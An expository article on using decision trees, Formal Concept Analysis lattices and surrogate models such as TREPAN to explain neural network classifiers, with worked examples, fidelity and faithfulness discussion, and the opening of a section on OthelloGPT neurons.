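# Decision trees and Formal Concept Analysis as human-readable explanations of neural network decisions

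## What a decision tree and a concept lattice show about a classifier

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as spam or not spam for an email. Many classifiers are neural networks, whose answers depend on a great many numbers set by a training procedure rather than by a person. Researchers restate those answers as decision trees or concept lattices so that people can read them. A decision tree is a sequence of yes-or-no questions that ends in an answer. A concept lattice is an ordered diagram that shows which objects share which attributes. It belongs to Formal Concept Analysis (FCA), a branch of applied mathematics that Rudolf Wille introduced in the early 1980s.

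Anyone who uses a decision tree or a concept lattice to explain a network needs to know how closely the explanation matches the network and whether a person can use it. A classifier with three inputs is enough to show how an explanation can meet one of these requirements without meeting the other.

### Why weights are not reasons

A neural network consists of units arranged in layers. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function. In a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, that function leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns anything else into zero, so for a given input the unit is either on or off. The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next, and a threshold on the last unit's value determines the class. Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the network's outputs agree well with a set of labelled examples.

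A neural network's weights need not mean anything to a reader. Schmitt (2026), in *Triadic Concept Analysis for Logic Interpretation of Simple Artificial Networks*, makes the common complaint that such numerical methods hide their decision logic. Even a single unit shows the difficulty. Suppose a unit takes three features, a, b and c, each on (1) or off (0), and answers "yes" when a + b + c is greater than 1.5, which happens when at least two features are on. All its weights are 1. If the weights become 2, 3 and 4 and the threshold becomes 4.5, the unit still gives the same answer on all eight inputs, because any two features together reach at least 5 and no single feature exceeds 4. Someone who read the new weights as reasons would conclude that c matters twice as much as a, yet swapping a and c never changes an answer. Weights are even harder to interpret in a larger network, because most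 units receive the outputs of other units, which have no names.

### The unit as a decision tree

Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) define a decision tree formally in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*. A tree has one root. Each internal node tests one feature, each edge leaving it is labelled with a set of values for that feature, and each end node, or leaf, is labelled with a class. Each path from root to leaf is an if-then rule, and every input fits exactly one path, so no two rules overlap.

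Here is a tree for the two-of-three unit:

```
a on?
|-- yes: b on?
|        |-- yes: answer YES
|        |-- no:  c on?
|                 |-- yes: answer YES
|                 |-- no:  answer NO
|-- no:  b on?
         |-- yes: c on?
         |        |-- yes: answer YES
         |        |-- no:  answer NO
         |-- no:  answer NO
```

The decision tree has 5 internal nodes and 6 leaves, and it agrees with the unit on every input. It has feature a at the root, although the unit's output depends on all three features in the same way. Any of the three could be at the root, and either of the other two could come next on each side, so twelve different trees compute the same function.

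McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*, call this predictive equivalence and show that it causes practical problems. One is that Gini importance, a standard score that measures how much the questions about a feature reduce class mixture, depends on the order of the questions. Over the eight inputs, a and b each get a quarter of the total importance in the tree above and c gets half, purely because c comes last. Missing values are another problem. If a is unknown, a reader cannot get past the root, even when b and c are both on and the answer must be "yes".

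McTavish and colleagues also counted how often different trees compute the same function. On COMPAS, a data set about rearrest after prison, they collected all the small trees that came within a set margin of the best one and found 12,785 trees on average, but only 2,135 different functions. To remove this duplication, they rewrite each tree as an OR of ANDs and shorten it as far as logic allows. They prove that two trees compute the same function exactly when their shortened forms match. For the unit, all twelve trees reduce to "(a and b) or (a and c) or (b and c)", with a matching formula for "no".

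The order of the questions has another effect, this time on the individual rules. The six paths are:

| Path | Answer | Needless condition | What suffices |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | yes | none | a, b |
| a, not b, c | yes | not b | a, c |
| a, not b, not c | no | a | not b, not c |
| not a, b, c | yes | not a | b, c |
| not a, b, not c | no | b | not a, not c |
| not a, not b | no | none | not a, not b |

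The rule "a, not b, c: yes" is true, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the absence of b helped. Turning b on could only have pushed the unit further towards "yes". The rule includes "not b" because the tree tests b before c.

Izza and colleagues call such a path redundant. They prove that a tree has no redundant path exactly when the conditions on every path form a prime implicant, meaning a set of conditions that guarantees the class but would not if you removed any one of them. The unit's prime implicants for "yes" are the pairs ab, ac and bc. All three pairs cover the input where a, b and c are all on, but two paths of a tree can't cover the same input, so all twelve trees contain needless conditions. The share of needless conditions on a path can be much larger than one in three. For a function that outputs "yes" when any of m features is on, Izza and colleagues show that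 every exact tree has a path with m conditions where one would be enough.

Redundant paths appear in nearly all the trees examined. When the tree-learning tool Interpretable AI was limited to a depth of six, between zero and 86% of paths were redundant across the thirty reported data sets. In published trees from algorithms that search for "optimal sparse" trees, between 55% and 75% of paths were redundant. One of these trees, for tic-tac-toe, has a path with five conditions, though two are enough for the prediction.

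The repair drops one feature from the path at a time and checks whether the remaining conditions still rule out every path to a different class. If they do, the feature stays out. For example, dropping "not b" from "a, not b, c" leaves a and c. Each of the three "no" paths contradicts at least one of these, so "not b" stays out. For the trees from Interpretable AI, the repair took an average of 0.06 seconds per tree.

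Pruning, the usual way of shrinking a tree, does not remove needless conditions from the rules that remain. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2026) explain in *Relevance-Aware Rule* that pruning removes whole branches, and every surviving leaf still inherits all the conditions above it. They trace needless conditions to the structure of the tree, where a question that raises the share of "yes" cases on one side lowers it on the other. Along the path "a, not b, c", the share rises from 1/2 to 3/4, drops back to 1/2 at "not b", and ends at 1. A condition is suspect if it moves the share away from the leaf's class, as "not b" does here, and in this tree the test picks out exactly the four needless conditions. Hong and colleagues treat the test only as grounds for suspicion. This is sensible because, in a tree whose leaves carry probabilities, a condition can leave the class unchanged and still separate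 reliable cases from doubtful ones.

Even after this repair, a path gives only one reason when there may be many. When all three features are on, the tree's reason is "a, b", but "a, c" and "b, c" are also sufficient. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) reports that a decision tree's answer for one image from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, has 482,185,073,664 sufficient reasons, some of them very different from each other.

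### The unit as a concept lattice

FCA starts from a table called a formal context, which records which objects in a set G have which attributes in a set M. For the unit, the objects are the eight possible inputs, written in the order abc, so 110 means a and b are on and c is off. The attributes are the three features and the answer "yes".

| Input | a | b | c | yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | | | | |
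| 100 | × | | | |
| 010 | | × | | |
| 001 | | | × | |
| 110 | × | × | | × |
| 101 | × | | × | × |
| 011 | | × | × | × |
| 111 | × | × | × | × |

Formal Concept Analysis builds its concepts with two operations, called derivation operators. Ignatov (2017), in *Introduction to Formal Concept Analysis and Its Applications in Information Retrieval*, writes both with a prime. For a set A of objects, A′ is the set of attributes that all of them have. For a set B of attributes, B′ is the set of objects that have all of them. For example, the inputs 110 and 101 share the attributes a and "yes". The inputs that have both attributes are 110, 101 and 111. Applying the first operator to these three inputs returns a and "yes" again, so further applications change nothing.

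A formal concept is a pair (A, B) that has settled in this sense, with A′ = B and B′ = A. The set of objects A is its extent and the set of attributes B its intent. In the table, a formal concept is a block of crosses that no further row or column can enlarge, once one has rearranged the rows and columns to bring the block together. The unit's context has twelve:

| Intent (shared attributes) | Extent (inputs that have them all) |
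|---|---|
| none | all eight |
| a | 100, 110, 101, 111 |
| b | 010, 110, 011, 111 |
| c | 001, 101, 011, 111 |
| yes | 110, 101, 011, 111 |
| a, yes | 110, 101, 111 |
| b, yes | 110, 011, 111 |
| c, yes | 101, 011, 111 |
| a, b, yes | 110, 111 |
| a, c, yes | 101, 111 |
| b, c, yes | 011, 111 |
| a, b, c, yes | 111 |

One formal concept lies below another when its extent is contained in the other's or, equivalently, when its intent contains the other's, because fewer objects share a larger set of attributes. Any two formal concepts have a closest one above both and a closest one below both, and an order with this property is a lattice. For example, {yes} is the closest concept above {a, yes} and {b, yes}, and {a, b, yes} is the closest below them. In the diagram, each formal concept is a circle, and 19 lines join neighbouring concepts. The attributes a, b and c occupy matching positions,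 so the diagram avoids the false ranking that the tree gave them.

The lattice also yields rules. An implication from A to B holds when every object with the attributes in A has those in B as well. Since implications follow from one another, FCA looks for a smallest set from which all the rest follow, the Duquenne-Guigues basis. Four attributes have sixteen subsets, and twelve of these are intents. The other four are ab, ac, bc and abc, each of which lacks the "yes" that always comes with it. The basis therefore consists of three implications:

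- a and b imply yes
- a and c imply yes
- b and c imply yes

The rule for abc follows from any of them. McTavish and colleagues' method extracts the same three conjunctions from the tree, with no needless conditions.

The basis has no rule for "no". An empty cell does not count as an attribute, so the input 000, whose row is empty, appears only in the top formal concept, whose objects have no attribute in common. Classical FCA in general represents only affirmative information, as Pan (2026) points out in *Formal Concept Analysis with Three Types of Negation*. The simplest remedy is to add the negation of each attribute. In *Optimization in Engine Design via Formal Concept Analysis using Negative Attributes*, Rodríguez-Jiménez, Cordero and colleagues (2016) redefine the derivation operators to return both the attributes that all objects in a set have and the attributes that they all lack.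 For the unit, this supplies the missing rules, such as "not a and not b imply no", but also triples the lattice from 12 formal concepts to 36. Their algorithm for finding the rules may need to consult the table 3^|M| − 2^|M| times, which is 65 times for four attributes and about 3.5 billion times for twenty.

*On Interpretability and Similarity in Concept-Based Machine Learning* (Kwuida and Ignatov, 2021) describes a method that keeps the "yes" and "no" examples in separate contexts. A positive hypothesis is an intent from the "yes" examples that none of the "no" examples fully matches, and a negative hypothesis is the reverse. In the paper's credit-scoring example with eight past applicants, a high salary is a reason for "yes" and secondary education is a reason for "no". A new applicant who has both stays unclassified. The example has reasons for "no" because every category, such as male,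 female, low salary or high salary, has its own column. On the unit's original table, the method finds no negative hypothesis because for every "no" input, some "yes" input has all the same attributes.

### Thresholds, missing rows and size

The features so far were on or off, but networks mostly work with continuous numbers. FCA first has to turn these into yes-or-no attributes, a step called scaling. Ignatov lists the standard methods. A nominal scale gives each category its own column. An ordinal scale uses a series of thresholds, so an exam mark of 8 gets crosses under "at most 8", "at most 9" and "at most 10". The choice of thresholds determines what the lattice can express. Suppose the unit's inputs can take any value between 0 and 1, and a feature gets a cross when it exceeds 0.5. The input (0.9, 0.4, 0.4) sums to 1.7 and gets "yes", while (0.9, 0.1, 0.1) sums to 1.1 and gets "no".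 Both have only one feature cross, under a, so no rule over these columns can separate them.

Trees learn their thresholds, but they have a similar problem. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) gives the example of a boundary along the line y = x. A tree that tests one coordinate at a time can only approximate this line in steps, so it needs many rules to express a simple idea, and those rules are no more informative to a person than a network's weights.

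An implication is guaranteed only for the objects in the context. If the row 100 is missing from the unit's table, "a implies yes" becomes a valid implication, though it is false of the unit. In Ignatov's example of five students, a student's mark determines their gender, plainly by coincidence. One can list every input for three binary features, but thirty features give more than a billion inputs. In practice, then, a context built from a network's answers is nearly always a sample, and its rules are exact only for that sample. A tree fitted to a sample also generalises from it and may be just as wrong on new inputs, but it gives an answer for each of them, which makes its errors easy to count.

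Size is the other constraint. A context with |G| objects and |M| attributes can have up to 2^min(|G|, |M|) formal concepts. For the unit, this bound is 2^4 = 16, and the actual number is 12. A table of n objects and n attributes reaches the bound of 2^n when each object lacks exactly one attribute and no two objects lack the same one. The inputs 110, 101 and 011 with the attributes a, b and c are a small example. *Some Notes on Polyadic Concept Analysis* (2022) cites a proof by Albano and Chornomaz that patterns of this kind are the only source of very large lattices. The "zoo" data set, a table of animals and their characteristics, gives 4,579 formal concepts, and *On the Lattice of Conceptual Measurements* (2020) shows a version cut down to 27. Trees can also grow exponentially, but a learner can stop one at any depth in exchange for a worse match.

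### Fidelity, faithfulness and comprehensibility

A surrogate is a readable model fitted to a network's outputs and used in its place for explanation. Its fidelity is the share of test inputs on which it gives the same answer as the network, and its accuracy is the share on which it gives the true label. For example, a tree with the single question "a on?" disagrees with the unit on 100 and 011, so its fidelity over the eight inputs is 75%. If the true label depends only on a, this tree is 100% accurate, while the full tree, which has 100% fidelity, is only 75% accurate. The full tree is still the better surrogate for someone who wants to understand the network, including its mistakes.

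In real experiments too, a surrogate can score well on one measure and poorly on the other. *Faithful to What?* (2025) fitted linear surrogates to networks on regression tasks, where the output is a number. In several cases the surrogate closely matched the network's outputs but predicted worse than the network, and sometimes worse than a linear model trained directly on the data. The surrogate missed part of what made the network predict well.

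A fidelity figure also depends on the test inputs. If the classifier answers "no" for 95% of them, a surrogate that always answers "no" scores 95% but explains nothing. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of how researchers evaluate explanations, traces the comparison of outputs back to work from 1995. It also notes that some authors report fidelity separately for each class when the classes are unbalanced, which would give the always-"no" surrogate a score of zero on "yes".

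Faithfulness is a broader property than fidelity. An explanation is faithful when it reflects what the network does, including the internal causes of its answers. Two small networks show that an explanation can have perfect fidelity without being faithful. The first has two ReLU units, which compute max(0, a + b + c − 1) and max(0, a + b + c − 2). Subtracting the second value from the first gives 1 when at least two features are on and 0 otherwise. The second network has three ReLU units, one for each pair of features, of the form max(0, a + b − 1), and answers "yes" when their sum exceeds 0.5. Both networks give the two-of-three answers on every input, but the first counts features while the second checks pairs. The three implications from the lattice have perfect fidelity to both networks, but they describe how only the second one works.

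*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) makes this distinction in general terms. Behavioural faithfulness means that the explanation and the model produce the same outputs, and explanatory faithfulness means that the steps of the explanation match the model's internal mechanisms. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which asks when one language model can stand in for another, adds an intermediate level, at which both models depend on the same parts of the input. For example, if the test inputs for the unit are only 000 and 111, the one-question surrogate has perfect fidelity, but switching a off in 111 changes the surrogate's answer and not the unit's.

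No procedure that uses only inputs and outputs can distinguish the two small networks, but such procedures work on any classifier, including one whose weights are private. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) follows standard usage in calling a method model-agnostic if it needs no knowledge of the classifier's internals and model-specific if it uses them. It also distinguishes global explanations, which cover the whole classifier, from local ones, which cover a single input and perhaps its neighbourhood.

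A method with access to a network's internals can use the weights or the activation pattern, which records which ReLU units are on for a given input. Over the eight inputs, the counting network has three activation patterns and the pair-checking network has five. In FCA, one can add a column to the context for each hidden unit. The implications "a and b imply that the first unit is on" and "the first unit on implies yes" then hold in the pair-checking network's context. They record only what occurs together, although they look like a mechanism. A hidden unit that detects a and b but has an outgoing weight of zero would satisfy the same two implications without influencing the answer. Showing that a unit causes the answer requires a further step, such as changing the unit's value and observing the output, or following the weights exactly.

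There is no single agreed measure of faithfulness. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) starts from the finding that existing criteria rank the same explanations differently, and traces these differences to what each criterion compares, how it assesses a comparison and how it combines the results. So a claim that one explanation is more faithful than another means little without the criterion used to compare them.

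Comprehensibility is how well people can follow and use an explanation. Researchers often approximate it by the explanation's size, which for the two-of-three unit depends heavily on the form. The tree has 11 nodes, and its six rules contain 16 conditions. The lattice has 12 circles and 19 lines. The implication basis has three rules with two conditions each, though it covers only "yes". A tree that allows m-of-n tests, as the TREPAN algorithm does, needs only one question, whether at least two of a, b and c are on. That tree has by far the fewest symbols, but it would take experiments with readers to learn whether people find one counting question easier than several plain ones. Kwuida and Ignatov mention that interpretability can mean how well a person understands the cause of a decision or how consistently they can predict the model's result. An explanation could do well on one and poorly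 on the other.

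## TREPAN: a tree learned by questioning the network

An m-of-n question tests whether at least m of n listed conditions hold, like the single counting question that covers the two-of-three unit. In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik introduced TREPAN, an algorithm that builds surrogate trees from such questions, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. Craven's 1996 doctoral thesis, *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, contains a later version of the algorithm and many more experiments. In it, Craven writes that the name also stands for "trees parroting networks".

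Ordinary tree learners such as C4.5 and CART work from a fixed table of labelled examples. Each question divides the examples among its branches, so the questions near the bottom of a tree are chosen using very few examples. One of Craven and Shavlik's data sets has 303 heart patients, so four levels of questions would leave an average of 19 on each of the 16 branches. A surrogate can avoid this shortage because it only has to match the network, which gives an answer for any input, including made-up ones. Craven and Shavlik call a network used this way an oracle. TREPAN needs only the oracle's answers, so it is model-agnostic.

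### How the tree grows

TREPAN first replaces the true label of every training example with the network's answer. It then starts from a single leaf and repeatedly turns one leaf into a question with two new leaves below it. The next leaf to expand is the one with the highest value of

f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

Here reach(n) is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at leaf n, and fidelity(n) is the share of those on which the tree already agrees with the network. A leaf with 10% of the inputs and 70% fidelity scores 0.03, so it comes before a leaf with 40% of the inputs and 95% fidelity, which scores 0.02. The order matters because TREPAN may stop before the tree is complete, and each new question should remove as much disagreement as possible. When Craven grew trees one full level at a time instead, fidelity on six data sets was almost the same. The main benefit of the rule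 was finer control over the tree's size.

Before choosing a question for a leaf, TREPAN generates artificial inputs if fewer than 1,000 training examples reach it, to bring the total to at least 1,000. Each artificial input must satisfy the conditions on the path from the root to the leaf. Within those limits, TREPAN draws each feature separately from its marginal distribution, which is how often each value occurs in the training data regardless of the other features. For a continuous feature, it estimates this distribution by placing a small bell curve over each observed value and adding up the curves. The network then labels the artificial inputs.

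TREPAN scores candidate questions by their gain ratio. A question's information gain is how much it reduces uncertainty about the class, measured in bits. The gain ratio divides this by the uncertainty about which branch an input will take. The search begins with the best question about a single feature and tries to extend it by adding conditions. Each addition either leaves m unchanged, so that "at least 2 of {a, b}" becomes "at least 2 of {a, b, c}", or raises m by one. The search continues as long as the score improves.

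For the two-of-three unit, with all eight inputs equally common, the test "a on?" has a gain ratio of 0.19. Adding b and raising m gives "at least 2 of {a, b}", which scores 0.38. Adding c and leaving m at 2 gives "at least 2 of {a, b, c}", which separates the classes completely and scores 1. The finished tree has one internal node and two leaves. It treats the three features alike, without the plain tree's false ranking or needless conditions.

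TREPAN avoids using the same feature in more than one m-of-n question on a path. Otherwise, finding an artificial input that satisfied all of those questions could become a hard logic problem.

A leaf becomes final when TREPAN is 95% confident that at least 95% of the inputs there get the same answer from the network. By the formula in Craven's thesis, 52 inputs in a row with the same answer are enough. The tree also stops growing when it reaches a size limit, which the user sets to keep it readable. In Craven and Shavlik's experiments, the limit was 15 internal nodes.

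### Results on four data sets

Craven and Shavlik used four tasks with two classes each:

- diagnosing heart disease (13 features, 303 patients)
- telling the party of members of the US Congress from their votes (15 features, 435 members)
- recognising promoters, the stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins (57 features, 468 examples)
- recognising DNA that codes for proteins (64 features, 20,000 examples)

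They compared TREPAN with C4.5, which tests one feature at a time, and with ID2-of-3, which uses m-of-n questions. Both learned from the true labels without using a network. The figures below are for test examples that no method used in training.

| Data set | Network accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | ID2-of-3 accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 74.6% | 94.1% |
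| Promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 83.5% | 85.7% |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 90.9% | 92.4% |
| Voting | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 87.8% | 95.9% |

The networks were the most accurate on every data set, followed by the TREPAN trees. TREPAN's lead over the two ordinary learners was statistically significant on every data set except promoters. So a tree that copied the network predicted the true labels better than trees trained directly on those labels. In Craven's thesis, however, an improved ID2-of-3 beat TREPAN at predicting the stress of letters in English words, a task called NETtalk. Craven attributes this mainly to the limit on tree size, since fidelity on that task kept rising as the trees grew.

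TREPAN's trees also had the fewest internal nodes:

| Data set | Nodes: TREPAN | Nodes: C4.5 | Nodes: ID2-of-3 | Symbols: TREPAN | Symbols: C4.5 | Symbols: ID2-of-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | 11.8 | 17.5 | 15.7 | 20.8 | 17.5 | 48.8 |
| Promoters | 9.2 | 11.2 | 12.6 | 23.8 | 11.2 | 47.5 |
| Protein coding | 10.0 | 155.0 | 66.0 | 36.0 | 155.0 | 455.3 |
| Voting | 11.2 | 20.1 | 19.2 | 20.8 | 20.1 | 77.3 |

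An m-of-n question counts as n symbols, one for each condition it lists. By this count, TREPAN's trees are larger than C4.5's on three of the four data sets, and about twice as large on promoters. TREPAN's clear success is on protein coding, where its trees have 10 internal nodes and C4.5's have 155.

Craven and Shavlik concluded that their trees are as comprehensible as ordinary ones. They measured size instead because comprehensibility is hard to measure, and they did not test the trees on people. One tree in Craven's thesis makes size look like a doubtful measure. It recognises protein-coding DNA with only two internal nodes, but the first checks whether at least 11 of 13 conditions hold, and the second whether at least 14 of 28 do. Each condition is the presence or absence of a three-letter DNA word. Anyone can apply such a test by counting, but there are about 40 million ways to pick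 14 conditions out of 28, so a reader learns little about which combinations matter. The first test in the thesis's voting tree is much easier to understand. It checks whether a member cast at least three of six listed votes, such as a vote for the budget resolution or against aid to El Salvador.

The networks were also small, each with at most one hidden layer of 5 to 40 units. The largest classifiers in the thesis were groups of twenty networks, with an average of 10,839 parameters per group. TREPAN doesn't use a network's internal structure, so it can be applied to larger networks, but these may compute functions that no small tree can match.

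### Inputs that never occur

Drawing each feature separately ignores the connections between features. Suppose a table of weather records has snow on 10% of days and temperatures above 25 °C on 30%. Separate draws will make 3% of the artificial days both hot and snowy. The network produces an output for such days, but nothing in its training made that output sensible, and the tree may use some of its few questions to reproduce it.

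Craven tested how much the artificial inputs help by leaving them out, so that TREPAN had only the real training examples with the network's answers. Fidelity fell on heart disease, promoters and NETtalk, but rose considerably on a task about faults in telephone lines. Craven's explanation is that many features in the telephone data depend on one another, so drawing their values separately gave a misleading sample. The later version of TREPAN re-estimates the distributions at individual nodes, from the examples that reach them, to reduce this problem, but this made almost no difference. Craven suggests using a model that represents the dependencies, such as a Bayesian network.

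Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) changed the sampling in this direction in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*. They fit a mixture of Gaussians to the training data, which describes the data as several bell-shaped clouds. Features are independent within a cloud, but hot days and snowy days can belong to different clouds. To draw an input for a leaf, the algorithm picks a cloud, favouring those with a large share of points that satisfy the path's conditions. It then draws each feature from the part of the cloud within the path's limits. On three data sets with neural networks, the resulting trees matched the network slightly better than CART trees did, with F1 scores of 0.956 against 0.949, 0.997 against 0.964 and 0.842 against 0.820. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and false positives.) The trees were also more stable. With 20,000 samples, two runs on a diabetes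 classifier chose the same question at 67% of nodes, compared with 25% for an older method that draws inputs from the whole distribution and discards those that miss the leaf. Bastani and colleagues prove that, as the number of samples grows, their tree approaches the one that the same procedure would build from unlimited samples, though even that tree may not match the network closely.

### What a fidelity figure leaves out

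*Interpreting Random Forests* (2026) gives the usual justification for surrogates, that people can interpret a surrogate in place of the black box if the two are similar enough. Whether a given fidelity is enough depends on which inputs they disagree on. Suppose 90% of inputs reach leaves with 99% fidelity and the other 10% reach leaves with 60%. The overall fidelity is about 95%, which hides the weaker agreement on that 10%. State and colleagues report a separate fidelity for each leaf, which would reveal the difference.

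TREPAN's rules allow errors to concentrate in rare cases. A leaf with 1% of the inputs and 50% fidelity scores 0.005, while a leaf with half the inputs and 98% fidelity scores 0.01. TREPAN therefore expands the larger leaf first, and the tree may reach its size limit before the rare group is split. The stopping test has a similar weakness. If the network gives a different answer for 1% of the inputs at a leaf, 52 random draws will miss all of them about 59% of the time. Craven made this choice deliberately, reasoning that a small tree often cannot match a network everywhere and should do best where data are common, but it is the wrong choice for someone with a rare disease or an unusual loan application.

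Disagreements between the tree and the network sometimes matter little. Craven extracted a tree with four internal nodes from a network that other researchers had trained to control elevators. The tree's choice to stop or continue matched the network's in 89.4% of situations with the kind of traffic used in training. Most disagreements occurred where the network rated the two actions as almost equally good.

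For the four original data sets, the published accuracy and fidelity averages together show how often the tree repeats the network's mistakes. With two classes, whenever the tree and the network disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. On promoters, the tree is wrong on 12.4% of examples, the network is wrong on 9.4%, and they disagree on 14.3%. Both are therefore wrong on (12.4 + 9.4 − 14.3) / 2, or about 3.75%, so the tree repeats only about 40% of the network's mistakes. The accuracy figures also show how much of the network's advantage over C4.5 the tree keeps.

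| Data set | Fidelity | Network's errors that the tree repeats | Network's lead over C4.5 that the tree keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | 94.1% | 90% | 80% |
| Promoters | 85.7% | 40% | 52% |
| Protein coding | 92.4% | 58% | 29% |
| Voting | 95.9% | 83% | 53% |

The tree is useful for learning where the network goes wrong on heart disease, but not on promoters. On protein coding, the tree agrees with the network more often than on promoters, but it loses most of the network's advantage over an ordinary tree.

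Some agreement is also inevitable, because two accurate classifiers must both be right on many of the same examples. On voting, C4.5 is right on 89.2% of examples and the network on 92.2%, so they must agree on at least 81.4%, even though C4.5 was trained without the network. TREPAN's 95.9% agreement is higher, but it is less impressive next to that minimum. Craven and Shavlik do not report how often the C4.5 trees agreed with the networks, which would have been a useful baseline.

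*Faithful to What?* gives a more extreme example, using linear surrogates instead of trees. It measures fit with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always giving the average. On a data set of medical insurance costs, the surrogate reached an R² of 0.92 against the network's predictions. Against the actual costs, the network scored 0.87, a linear model trained directly on the data scored 0.78, and the surrogate scored only 0.67. On California house prices, the surrogate's match with the network also varied with income, from about 0.65 for middle incomes to 0.29 for the lowest tenth.

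These results do not apply directly to trees, and TREPAN's trees beat C4.5's on all four data sets. A surrogate's low accuracy becomes a problem when people use the surrogate to learn why the network predicts well, because fidelity can be high even when the surrogate misses the reason.

### Local trees and deeper networks

Even if no small tree matches a network everywhere, one might still match it near a single input. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) makes many slightly altered copies of the input and runs the network on them. It then fits a simple model to the network's outputs, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The simple model is usually linear, but it can also be a tree.

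In *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026) tried this on networks with four hidden layers of 512, 256, 128 and 64 units, much larger than those in Craven and Shavlik's experiments. They measured fidelity as the R² between the surrogate's and the network's outputs on the altered copies. Ordinary trees scored from 0.40 on a wine data set to 0.89 on California house prices, and beat linear surrogates on six of eight data sets.

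Bouyahia and Kalogeratos then varied the number of hidden layers. The fidelity of ordinary trees levelled off or fell after two or three layers. Linear surrogates did worse, and their fidelity often dropped below 0.2 with three or more layers. Their explanation is that a tree cuts the input space along one feature at a time, while deeper networks produce smooth, curved boundaries. Looking only at a small neighbourhood evidently does not remove this difficulty.

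Their remedy is a neural decision tree, which replaces each yes-or-no question with a gradual one. An ordinary question gives +1 or −1 depending on which side of the threshold a value lies, while the gradual version gives tanh(γu), where u is the signed distance from the threshold and γ controls how sharp the change is. The method starts from an ordinary tree and adjusts the thresholds and leaf values together to match the network. This improved fidelity over ordinary trees on all eight data sets, for instance from 0.69 to 0.79 on breast cancer and from 0.44 to 0.58 on handwritten digits. Fidelity also fell less as the networks became deeper.

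Bouyahia and Kalogeratos set the sharpness to γ = 1. In the starting tree, a value 0.1 above its threshold then gives a response of about 0.1 instead of 1. An input therefore follows many paths at once, and any single path from root to leaf is only part of the calculation. This casts doubt on their claim that a reader can still trace such a path. A larger γ makes the questions clear again, but it also brings back the hard cuts that the method was meant to avoid. The experiments measure fidelity and the consistency of the explanations, but not whether people can follow them.

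### Provably optimal surrogate trees

TREPAN and Bastani and colleagues' method are greedy, meaning that they choose the question that looks best at the moment and never revise it. Suppose a network answers "yes" when exactly one of a and b is on, and all four inputs are equally common. Neither "a on?" nor "b on?" has any gain, because each leaves an even split of "yes" and "no" answers on both sides. A learner that considers only such questions and stops when the gain is zero, as Bastani and colleagues' does, returns a single leaf with 50% fidelity. A tree with three questions would match the network perfectly. *Interpretability via Model Extraction* (2017), a shorter account of the same method, defends greedy growth partly on the grounds that it puts more relevant features higher in the tree, but this reasoning fails when features matter only in combination.

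Greedy search also makes a poor result hard to interpret. TREPAN's 85.7% on promoters could mean that no tree of that size does better, or that the search missed a better one. An exact algorithm could show which is true. *Surrogate Graph Partitioning for Spatial Prediction* (2025) explains that practical methods rely on shortcuts because constructing an optimal tree is NP-complete, which means no known algorithm is fast in every case. It adds that faster computers have encouraged work on exact algorithms, and that these algorithms make trees more useful as surrogates.

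Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, write the task as minimising

L(g, h) + λR(g)

where L measures the disagreement between the surrogate g and the network h, R measures the surrogate's complexity, and λ sets the price of complexity. If R counts internal nodes, L is the share of inputs with different answers and λ is 0.01, an extra question is worthwhile only if it removes disagreement on more than 1% of inputs. Vidal and Ferry point out that existing programs for optimal trees could solve this problem directly once someone replaces the true labels with the network's outputs. This is a proposal, not an experiment on a network.

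Such a tree would be optimal only for the inputs in the sample. If the sample contains hot, snowy days, the program will fit those too, so better optimisation makes good sampling more important. Vidal and Ferry also cite Cynthia Rudin's objection that an approximate surrogate adds another layer of opacity and possible error. Under a stricter approach, the tree must give the same answer as the original model on every possible input. Vidal and Maximilian Schiffer showed in 2020 how to find the smallest single tree that does this for a classifier that combines the votes of many trees, although even checking whether a given tree matches such a classifier is NP-hard. Exact trees are also possible for small ReLU networks.

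Vidal and Ferry suggest a compromise between these approaches, which is to require exact agreement only on plausible inputs, such as those in regions that contain data. The tree would no longer have to agree on inputs like snow at 25 °C, so it could be smaller. But someone would have to decide which inputs are plausible, and a rule based on where the data lie could exclude the same rare cases that TREPAN tends to neglect.

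## OthelloGPT: trees that describe single neurons, tested by intervention

TREPAN and its successors fit a tree to a network's answers, so the tree can't show how the network reaches them. A tree can also describe a single neuron inside the network by predicting its activity from the input. Researchers can then change the neuron and check whether the network's answers change as the tree implies. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, did both for OthelloGPT, a network that predicts moves in the board game Othello.

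### A network with known rules

Two people play Othello on an 8 × 8 board. The game starts with four discs in the centre, and the players take turns adding one. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the mover's discs. The trapped discs then change colour.

OthelloGPT is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with 25 million parameters. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained it on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Given a list of the squares played so far, it outputs a probability for each of the 60 playable squares. Because the training moves were random, the best possible prediction spreads the probability evenly over the legal moves. OthelloGPT's top choice is illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.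 Li and colleagues also trained a copy without any of the games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was still only 0.02%, so memorised games can't explain the accuracy.

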